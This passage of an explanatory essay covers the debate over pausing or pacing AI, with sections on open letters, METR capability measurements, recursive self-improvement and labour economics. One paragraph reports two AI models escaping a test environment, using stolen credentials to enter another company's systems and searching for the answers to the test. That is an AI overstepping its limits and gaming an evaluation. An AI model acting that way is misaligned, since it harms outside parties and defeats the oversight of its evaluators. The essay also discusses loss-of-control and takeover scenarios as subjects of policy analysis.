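# Will people adapt to AI, or will AI change and replace them? Displacement and loss of control in the debate over pausing AI

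## What the worry is and how it entered the debate over pausing AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns how to perform a task from data or experience, rather than following instructions that someone wrote for it. Since 2023, a growing number of people, including some who build the most capable systems, have asked companies and governments to stop or slow its development. One reason they give is that people will not have time to adjust as AI systems take over what people do, change how they think and live, and eventually make decisions that people used to make.

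People adapt to a technology by changing their skills, jobs, laws, institutions and habits to keep it useful and its harms tolerable. With earlier machines, they did much of this on terms they chose. Cars killed drivers and pedestrians, for example, and states responded with driving licences, speed limits and seat-belt laws. The worry about AI is that people will have to conform to whatever AI systems and the organisations that run on them require, and that those organisations will do without anyone who doesn't. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, expressed a similar worry in March 2026, when it summed up its Pro-Human AI Declaration as a demand that "AI serve humanity, not the reverse".

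Stated this broadly, the worry is hard to argue for or against. It contains at least four claims that people often fail to distinguish, and evidence for one may not support another.

### Four claims inside one worry

The claim about speed is that AI capabilities grow faster than schools, courts, legislatures and firms can change. This could be true even if AI is not malicious and does not cause mass unemployment. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, relied on this claim in a podcast interview in July 2026. He said developers might have to slow down to leave "enough time for society to harden" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted in September, the writers asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a common framework for limiting their speed, because the advances were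 "likely to exceed the current speed of government action".

The replacement claim is that machines will do the work that people are now paid to do. Displacement is the loss of a task or job to a machine, whether or not the worker finds other work. For example, a bookkeeper who hands the ledgers to software and spends the freed hours advising clients has lost a task but may well be better off. More than 200 researchers and economists, including 15 Nobel laureates, based a joint statement, *We Must Act Now*, on displacement and urged government and industry to deal with AI's economic and social effects.

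People who keep their jobs and salaries could still have reason to worry about AI, because using it to read, write and make decisions may weaken their skills and change their beliefs and tastes. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, warned of "near total intellectual dependence", in which people stop understanding the systems they rely on, and of a culture in which nonhuman minds make or select most of what people read, hear and watch.

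Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it. This could happen abruptly, if a system worked against its makers. It could also happen through gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their roles.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, accepts one of these claims and rejects another. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he considers the fear of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown, but calls "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger because AI "will mediate all of our information diet". So he expects AI to shape what people read and believe while a few organisations stay in charge of it. This fear presupposes that somebody can control the technology. It may also count against a slowdown, because some sceptics argue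 that rules written with doomsday in mind could favour the technology giants over smaller competitors and so produce the concentration LeCun wants to avoid.

Much of the argument about control concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. Aguirre points out that this leaves open whose aims count. A system might obey its user, or it might follow its own goals and constraints while acting broadly in humanity's interest. Other systems fall in between, mostly obeying but refusing to harm others or break the law. He also holds that many of the risks would remain even if researchers solved the technical problem. Job loss is one example, since a customer-service system that does exactly what its owner wants is the one most likely to replace the owner's staff. Alignment may not ensure control either. In a November 2026 essay, Altman and his colleague Greg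 Brockman imagined successfully building perfectly aligned AI and still warned that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported.

### A six-month pause: the letter of March 2023

All four claims appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, about a week earlier. The signers asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

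A pause is a halt, usually temporary, in training more powerful AI systems, while existing systems keep running. The institute said in the letter that it did not mean "a pause on AI development in general", and advocates still have to repeat the point. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, remarks that many people who hear about slowing AI imagine someone shutting down ChatGPT, but that companies could stop building stronger models tomorrow and everyone could keep using the current ones.

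The institute made its case for the pause in four questions. Should people let machines fill their information channels with propaganda? Should they automate all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones"? Should they develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"? Should they risk losing control of their civilization? The question about propaganda concerns AI changing people, and the one about jobs concerns AI replacing them. The question about nonhuman minds concerns both replacement and control, since minds that made people obsolete would take over their work and probably their power to make decisions. The institute addresses speed at the end of the letter, where it imagines a long "AI summer" that would "give society a chance to adapt".

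The proposed pause addressed some of these fears better than others. Laboratories and independent experts would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which mainly address loss of control. For economic and political disruption, the institute asked policymakers to create well-resourced institutions, which would take longer than six months to build. The pause would not have protected many jobs either, because firms could have kept using GPT-4. The research that the institute cited on the risks of AI included an early study of how language models of that generation might affect the labour market.

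The signers included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; the businessmen Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak; and the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. The Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023, and its *FLI Open Letters* page later showed 31,810. Signatures from the first days warrant some caution, because Kelly reported in *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* that LeCun denied having signed and rejected the letter's premise, and that other names had begun to disappear from the list.

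The laboratories did not pause, and critics of the letter emphasized different dangers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that a sufficiently intelligent misaligned AI might cause human extinction, wanted an indefinite pause because he thought alignment could take decades to solve. The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and others thought the letter was sensational and wanted attention on harms that AI was already causing.

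### A conditional ban: the statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute followed up with a narrower proposal on 22 October 2025, which Bloomberg reported the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is both broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in".

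Superintelligence is AI that outperforms all humans at cognitive tasks, but the institute has described the range of tasks in two ways. The statement's preamble uses "essentially all", while the announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most". The difference matters to someone worried about work, because a system that outperforms everyone at most tasks still leaves some that people do better.

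The prohibition would last until its conditions are met, rather than for a set period like the pause. Russell, who signed again, said it was not a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures. The preamble cites economic obsolescence and disempowerment, losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, dangers to national security, and possible human extinction. Most of its argument concerns replacement and loss of control. The worry that people will adapt too slowly appears only in the objection to a "rush".

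Of the two conditions, scientific consensus on safety addresses only the fear of losing control. It doesn't settle whether a safe and obedient superintelligence would leave anyone with work. Public buy-in covers more, since voters could withhold it over jobs, culture or anything else they cared about. Meanwhile, companies could keep automating office work with systems that fall short of superintelligence. The institute doesn't oppose AI tools in general, and says it wants controllable ones for health, energy and education.

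The coalition was much wider than in 2023. Bengio, Wozniak, Harari and Acemoglu signed again. New signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and several religious leaders. It is less clear how many people signed in total. One copy of the statement's site shows 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition, while the Future of Life Institute gives 134,015 in its list of open letters.

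To show that public consent was missing, the institute released its own national poll. In the poll, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That figure seems to include everyone outside the 5%. If so, he overstated the result, because a person can dislike unregulated development and still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

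### Tools for slowing down: the employees' letter of July 2026

The next large call came on 28 July 2026, when employees of companies that build frontier models (the most capable general AI models at a given time) published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They were concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The signers wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating that research, and that capabilities might then outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Because each company and each country was under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for limiting the speed of automated AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

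A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed a security breach that alarmed many in the field. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they searched for the answers to a test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. Because people regained control, the episode was not a loss of control in the full sense.

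The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and soon passed 1,200. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi shared a rough tally that compares names on the letter's site with staff numbers on LinkedIn. By that count, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Senior staff were heavily represented among the signers.

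The employees' text uses two of the four claims. It presents loss of control as the danger and an option "to buy time" as the remedy, which is the claim about speed. It does not mention jobs or the effects of AI on its users' minds, although Acemoglu and thousands of others had signed on to both claims in 2023. Some other advocates of slowing down still include job loss. The AI Futures Project's plan of July 2026, previewed in Axios' *First look* (2026), names mass job loss alongside loss of control and governments' lack of time.

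The signers disagree among themselves, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at something like 40%, which he calls very approximate. Dean Ball of OpenAI expects things to go extraordinarily well given even moderate prudence. Stephanie Chan, another signer, worries that AI may progress "far more quickly than societies and states can adapt". The wording was broad enough for all of them to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could wipe out humanity, complained that "emerging risks" could mean that month's security failures or machines that replace humanity. thezvi agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks it had to be, so that people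 could sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger.

"Pacing" means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development without stopping it. Amodei explicitly asked the industry for this in a September essay. According to *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026), he wanted capabilities to wait for safety research to catch up. Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta after the Hugging Face breach and demanded a pause.

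How much these positions differ depends on the speed of AI progress people have in mind. The AI safety researcher Daniel Eth compares a pause to braking, and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine onto a car already doing 65 miles an hour. Ball has said that he and most of the signers he knows envisage a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's". That might help keep automated research under supervision, but it offers little to anyone who objects that schools, courts and labour markets cannot keep up with the present rate.

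## How fast AI advances and how fast institutions respond

The claim that people will not have time to adjust compares how fast AI improves with how fast laws, firms and habits change. The American sociologist William Ogburn gave this kind of gap its usual name, "cultural lag", in *Social Change* (1922). He argued that the parts of a culture depend on each other but change at different speeds. New machines and methods tend to come first, and the rules and customs fitted to the old ones catch up later. Ogburn thought this delay caused much social trouble.

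One of his examples was the injured factory worker. American factories filled with dangerous machinery in the decades after the Civil War, but a worker who lost a hand still had to sue the employer under rules judges had developed for small workshops, and these suits usually failed. Most states passed workers' compensation laws only between 1910 and 1920.

Some of that delay was ordinary slowness, but people who gain from a delay can also prolong it. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) cites the historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz's account of how steam-age industrialists argued that rapid innovation made rules obsolete. Deadly boiler explosions remained frequent into the early 1900s.

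### From invention to changed institutions

A new AI capability usually changes little outside the laboratory until people take several further steps. Arvind Narayanan (2026) describes four stages in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul: better methods, products built on them, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work around the new tool. Economists use the term "diffusion" for the spread of a technology from the laboratory into everyday use by firms, governments and people.

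Each stage has its own delays. Narayanan points out that people use language models through products such as coding agents, programs that let a model write, run and correct software. Somebody has to design those products and make them reliable.

Adoption then depends on trust. A reader of Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, imagined using AI to rewrite shared software so that it ran three times faster. Colleagues would still have to understand and check the new version and trust the AI that wrote it, and the reader thought there was a good chance they would never accept it. Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, complains in Mint that AI may solve famous mathematical problems, but his own bank has yet to build a chatbot that can sort out a funds transfer.

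Reorganisation takes longest. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric one, left the rest of the building as it was, and gained little. The gains came when they rearranged the factory around the assembly line, which they could do because electric power can go wherever a machine needs it. According to Narayanan, this took 40 years and required new labour laws and new ways of training, hiring and firing workers. He believes the equivalent stage for AI will also take decades and has barely begun even in software engineering, where coding agents are already common.

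### The pace of AI

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, produces the best-known measure of how fast they improve. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks and give the same tasks to AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the system succeeds at 50% of the time. The original study combined three sets of tasks, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. The easiest set contained fragments of software work that take a person one to 30 seconds, and the hardest included research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours.

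In METR's January 2026 table, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for its GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In spring 2026, METR put the horizon for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It could not be more precise because it has few tasks that long and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

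Estimates of the doubling time have varied. METR's first, in 2025, was seven months. Its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave 89 days for the period since 2024, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later gave roughly four months. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends on four other measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, which it attributed to reasoning models, systems that work through a problem in steps before they answer. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR had warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

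### The pace of firms and legislatures

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they used AI in any of their functions during the previous two weeks. About 18% had in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, a rise of roughly a fifth in eight months. The length of tasks AI can complete would have quadrupled in that time if it had followed the trend of doubling every four months.

The Census figure counts a shop whose owner drafts an email with a chatbot the same as a company that has rebuilt its accounts department around AI, so it is a poor measure of how much has changed inside firms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity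 by 1.4% over the next three years. Individuals have adopted AI faster than organisations. Torreggiani and colleagues quote a Microsoft institute's estimate that 17.8% of the world's working-age population uses AI, a large share for a kind of product few people had heard of before late 2022.

The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during negotiations over the Act, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission's proposal had not included. The Act entered into force in August 2024, more than three years after it was proposed. Its bans on practices such as social scoring applied from February 2025. Its duties for makers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2026.

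The most extensive duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Many of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, which took effect six days before that date, postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards firms needed to comply were not ready. If the December 2027 date holds, the rules will cover employers and banks more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

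### Nine doublings

Suppose the length of the tasks that the best AI systems can do doubles every four months, and a law takes three years to go from proposal to enforcement. Task length would double nine times in those three years, which multiplies it by 512. If the best systems could do one-hour tasks when the law was proposed, they could do tasks that take a person 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work, by the time it was enforced.

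The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Over three years, the increase is about 35-fold with METR's original seven months and about 5,000-fold with 89 days. Nobody knows whether any of these rates will hold for that long.

Even if one did, people's lives would not change 512-fold, partly because task length has no fixed relation to the share of work that AI can do. If most of an accountant's work comes in pieces of an hour or two, an improvement from 100-hour tasks to 200-hour tasks may change nothing for the accountant, though an earlier one from 30 minutes to two hours could have changed a great deal.

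METR's tasks are also unusually tidy. They come mainly from software and research, with clear instructions and results that a researcher can score. The measure requires a model to succeed only half the time, which would be a poor rate for a payroll system. According to Second Thoughts, by 2018 language models were beating people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, likes METR's measure for the narrower reason that it tests the skills that matter for automating AI research.

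Not every law goes out of date as AI capabilities rise. Legislators don't rewrite the speed limit when a manufacturer builds a faster engine, because the limit applies to how people drive. Similarly, a rule that makes employers liable for discriminatory hiring applies whether they use a person, a spreadsheet or a frontier model. Rules that name particular capabilities or kinds of system go out of date much faster, as European legislators found when ChatGPT appeared.

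### AI as normal technology

In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a general view of AI's future on slow diffusion. They think AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, but that, like electricity, it will do so at a speed set by people and organisations. They expect workers, schools and courts to have decades to adjust, even if capabilities double repeatedly in the laboratory. In his keynote, Narayanan says he expects this to hold "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, and adds that no laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work.

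The historical argument seems strong for established organisations, and the survey of executives supports it. It gives less reason to think that everyone will have time to adapt. AI reaches some people earlier than the average, and Narayanan himself notes that software engineers and AI researchers already have to work out how to adapt. Competition can also speed up adoption. Rajan describes a joint venture, Ode, through which Anthropic places its engineers in companies outside the technology industry. He expects that once a few banks have much better chatbots, the others will come under pressure to follow, and he concludes that society is not ready for a large-scale rollout.

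Another problem is that harmful uses of AI often skip the slow stages. A bank must satisfy its auditors, lawyers and customers before it hands a process to AI, while a thief who wants to rob the bank needs only the software. Torreggiani and colleagues mention an open-source AI tool, made for testing computer security, that exposed data on more than 65,000 people at South Korean financial institutions in October 2026. So slow diffusion may give a bank clerk years to prepare for displacement without giving the bank's security team any extra time.

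### Could AI remove the delays?

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people had to redesign factories to use electricity, whereas an AI system might be able to plan its own introduction. It might study how a firm works, write the missing software, train the staff and correct its own mistakes. AI systems might also improve AI itself, and so gain these abilities much sooner than the present trend suggests. These are separate possibilities, and researchers have much more evidence on the second.

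Cunningham and colleagues model it as a feedback loop. Better AI helps researchers find more efficient algorithms, meaning ways to reach the same capability with less computing power. More efficient algorithms produce better AI, which helps the researchers again. Working against this is the tendency of good ideas to become harder to find. The question is whether the loop is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating when nobody adds researchers or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In a simplified form, it happens if

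(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1.

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. The paper uses 1 for the return to research, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. It uses 6.5 for the response of capability to efficiency, based on data from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The middle term must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

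They have almost no direct evidence on that middle term, so they make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. By April 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. That is below the threshold, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true return lower still. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the return has been rising, so the newest models could be above the threshold.

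Crossing the threshold would not necessarily transform the economy either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could advance much faster than broad ones because a computer can quickly check whether an algorithm has sped up, whereas it takes longer to find out whether a school has a better curriculum.

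Progress may also come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two equally costly processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process almost free nearly halves the total cost, and then the gains stop. Institutions can also slow AI down. The paper cites a report in The Economist that developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. If progress depends on building more data centres, slow planning decisions also delay the next model.

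Seven weeks later METR published new evidence from inside Anthropic, where its staff had worked from 12 August to 29 October with access to internal data, unreleased models and employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. They were confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers.

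Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speedup could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI was speeding up the research, though it was hard to say exactly by how much.

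The figures METR did publish are uncertain. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the improvement. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the best internal model made them 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because a person who works faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

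METR's finding is consistent with the paper by Cunningham, who works at METR, and colleagues. A company can double its pace while the loop stays below the threshold, because it keeps adding staff and chips and each new model helps more than the last. But the finding makes their September estimate seem out of date. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the unreleased models finished training between July and October, after the period that the 9% describes.

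In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck. METR reported no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it said that it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

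Hanson doubts the acceleration itself. He writes that the doubling could be a one-time jump, or could reflect companies training their models to do well on the tests. He also argues that even real gains in mathematics and coding would take decades to spread through the economy, because a system that excels at them would not learn most other jobs much faster. As evidence, he cites AI's small effect on other occupations, the lack of a visible rise in what employers spend on programmers, and AI companies' revenue, which he says has levelled off. The revenue claim is questionable, because in late September Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, up from over $40 billion in August reports. A reader of his blog objected that it is too early to draw conclusions from wages, because few firms have gone through even one annual hiring plan since coding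 agents became clearly useful.

On the narrower question of diffusion, Hanson and Narayanan have the better evidence so far. METR measured faster progress in a laboratory, which shortens the first of Narayanan's stages and perhaps the second. Nobody has yet shown AI agents taking a large organisation through the last two. The agents would need broad abilities, and also access to accounts, money and legal authority, which people can withhold. New firms might avoid this problem, since a company that starts out with AI agents has no existing operations to reorganise. Some institutions cannot go much faster however good the software is. For example, elections are held on fixed dates, and defendants need time to prepare a case.

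Decades of delay would still not settle whether people can cope. Infobae's *La revolución de los modelos de lenguaje pone a prueba los límites* (2025) reports that Kinniment, who worked on METR's original study, told IEEE Spectrum in 2025 that growth well short of a runaway explosion could strain the world's capacity to adapt. Anthropic, the company with the best view of the acceleration, has had trouble keeping its own safety reporting up to date. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public risk report Anthropic issued in August "overall understates" how much its progress was accelerating. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those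 models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What adaptation consists of

Narayanan mostly uses "adaptation" for the changes that let people benefit from AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) focuses on changes that protect people from it, and defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. Restricting what companies build or release does not count, because that changes the capability or its spread. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and building sea walls.

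Their framework traces harm through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. People can adapt at the last three stages, by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm, or remedying the damage.

The paper's main example is a criminal who uses AI to write personal emails that trick a company's employees into giving him access to secret files. The company can make this harder by keeping staff names and contact details private, and the state can deter it with a credible threat of punishment. If the emails still arrive, trained employees and warning software may stop them from working, and letting only a few people open the most sensitive files limits the damage from a mistake. If the criminal gets in, false documents planted among the real ones make the stolen material less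 useful to a buyer. The same scheme can cover job loss, where compensating people who lose work to AI is a remedy.

These measures take very different amounts of time. A company can train its staff in a few weeks, but a treaty for prosecuting criminals across borders may take years. Institutions therefore don't have a single speed to compare with AI's, and a society can often begin with quick defences while it works on slow ones. But it has to start before the harm is widespread, which the American states did not do for injured factory workers.

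How long institutions have to respond depends partly on how fast AI capabilities become cheap. Bernardi and colleagues note that training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. Governments can supervise a few large developers, but supervising everyone who could afford to train a dangerous system would be impractical and probably undesirable. On this argument, restrictions on the leading companies work best for a limited period after a capability first appears, and people need to build their defences during that period. It may be short, since Rajan estimates that Chinese models are only a few months behind the leading American ones.

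## When machines replace human work and when they raise its value

Slow adoption delays displacement, but it does not determine whether workers end up richer or poorer. Machines have raised the pay of some people whose work they partly took over. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better than they could. There are more radiologists today than in 2016, and they earn more. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk he gave in May, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) says this is because radiologists do much more than read scans. He thinks automating 75% of the tasks in such a job can raise the wage. An Uber driver is in a worse position because a self-driving car takes over the whole job.

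### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists usually analyse this difference with a task model. Producing anything requires a set of tasks, and a firm gives each one to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. In Joseph Zeira's 1998 version, as described by Aghion, Jones and Jones, people do each task until somebody automates it, and then capital (machines, buildings and software) does it. Daron Acemoglu and the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo built on this to explain how a new machine can both reduce and increase the demand for labour.

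A typical contract at a translation agency might need ten hours of a translator's time, eight to write a draft and two to check it and settle questions with the client. If software takes over the drafting and the number of contracts stays the same, the agency needs only a fifth of the hours it used to pay for. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect.

The agency can also charge less, so clients send it documents they would not have paid to translate before. Each extra contract needs two hours of checking. The agency would need five times as many contracts to keep all its translators busy, and it may not get them. But clients who save money on translation will spend it on something else, which also takes labour to produce. The productivity effect is the extra demand for labour that cheaper production creates.

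Over a longer period, people also invent new tasks. The agency might start auditing machine translations for courts and hospitals. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this reinstatement, because it brings labour back into production. Reinstatement has been important historically. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940.

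Whether pay rises depends on how these effects add up. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share, which is the part of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital. Automation tends to raise output per worker and lower the labour share. If the labour share falls from 60% to 50%, output per worker has to rise by more than 20% for the average wage to rise. If it rises by only 10%, the average wage falls even though the country is richer. New tasks help because they push the labour share back up.

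A mediocre machine can be worse for workers than a brilliant one. Acemoglu and Restrepo describe "so-so" technologies such as self-checkout, which shifts scanning from cashiers to customers but saves the supermarket little, so it creates hardly any new demand to make up for the lost jobs. In American data, they found that displacement had sped up since the late 1980s and that new tasks had appeared more slowly than in the previous four decades.

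### Acemoglu's estimate of 2024

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) uses the task model to estimate how much AI would add to productivity over ten years. The gain is roughly the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

To estimate the share, he started with about 20%, based on a study of which tasks language models could help with. Research on computer vision suggested that firms could profitably automate about 23% of such tasks within a decade, which reduced the share to 4.6%. To estimate the saving, he averaged the results of early experiments, in which AI cut labour costs by about 27%. Because firms also have other costs, this was equal to 14.4% of their total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gave a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the whole ten years. He thought even this was probably too high, because the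 experiments had tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

The estimate is now mainly of historical interest because the experiments used tools from 2022 and 2023, before coding agents, and the multiplication leaves out anything AI might do that nobody does today. Even then, economists disagreed about the inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as much, according to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). By July 2026, hundreds of economists had signed *We Must Act Now*, in which they warned of a possible transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say we must act now on AI's economic impact* (2026).

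Acemoglu has since turned to what kind of AI companies build. ShanghaiTech University's *AI 对经济的影响、制度设计和经济学范式改变* (2026), a policy note on AI and the economy, discusses his 2026 work with Autor and Simon Johnson. The three economists argue for "pro-worker AI", tools that make human expertise more valuable instead of replacing it. Axios has reported similar proposals from economists who want more federal research grants and a change to the tax code, which now gives firms better breaks for buying machines than for hiring people.

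Acemoglu's low estimate is not reassuring. In his model, automation hurts workers when it saves little, because there is little extra output to make up for the tasks they lose. He also signed both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement.

### Weak links

Acemoglu's figure is small because he expected AI to affect few tasks. Jones expects AI to become extremely capable but still predicts a modest effect on growth for the next decade or two. He gives his reasons in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), an article with the same title as his talk, in the summer issue of the Journal of Economic Perspectives.

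A weak link is a task that is still done slowly and limits total output however fast the other tasks become. The economist Michael Kremer took his version of the idea partly from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber ring had turned brittle in the cold. Jones gives the example of economists, who have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as their colleagues had in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. One reason is that a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though the computer can then invert it very quickly.

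How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If the elasticity is zero, one task can't make up for another at all, just as a factory with extra wheels but no extra engines can't build more cars. If it is one or above, an unlimited amount of one task would make output unlimited. Jones works through the case where the elasticity is one half.

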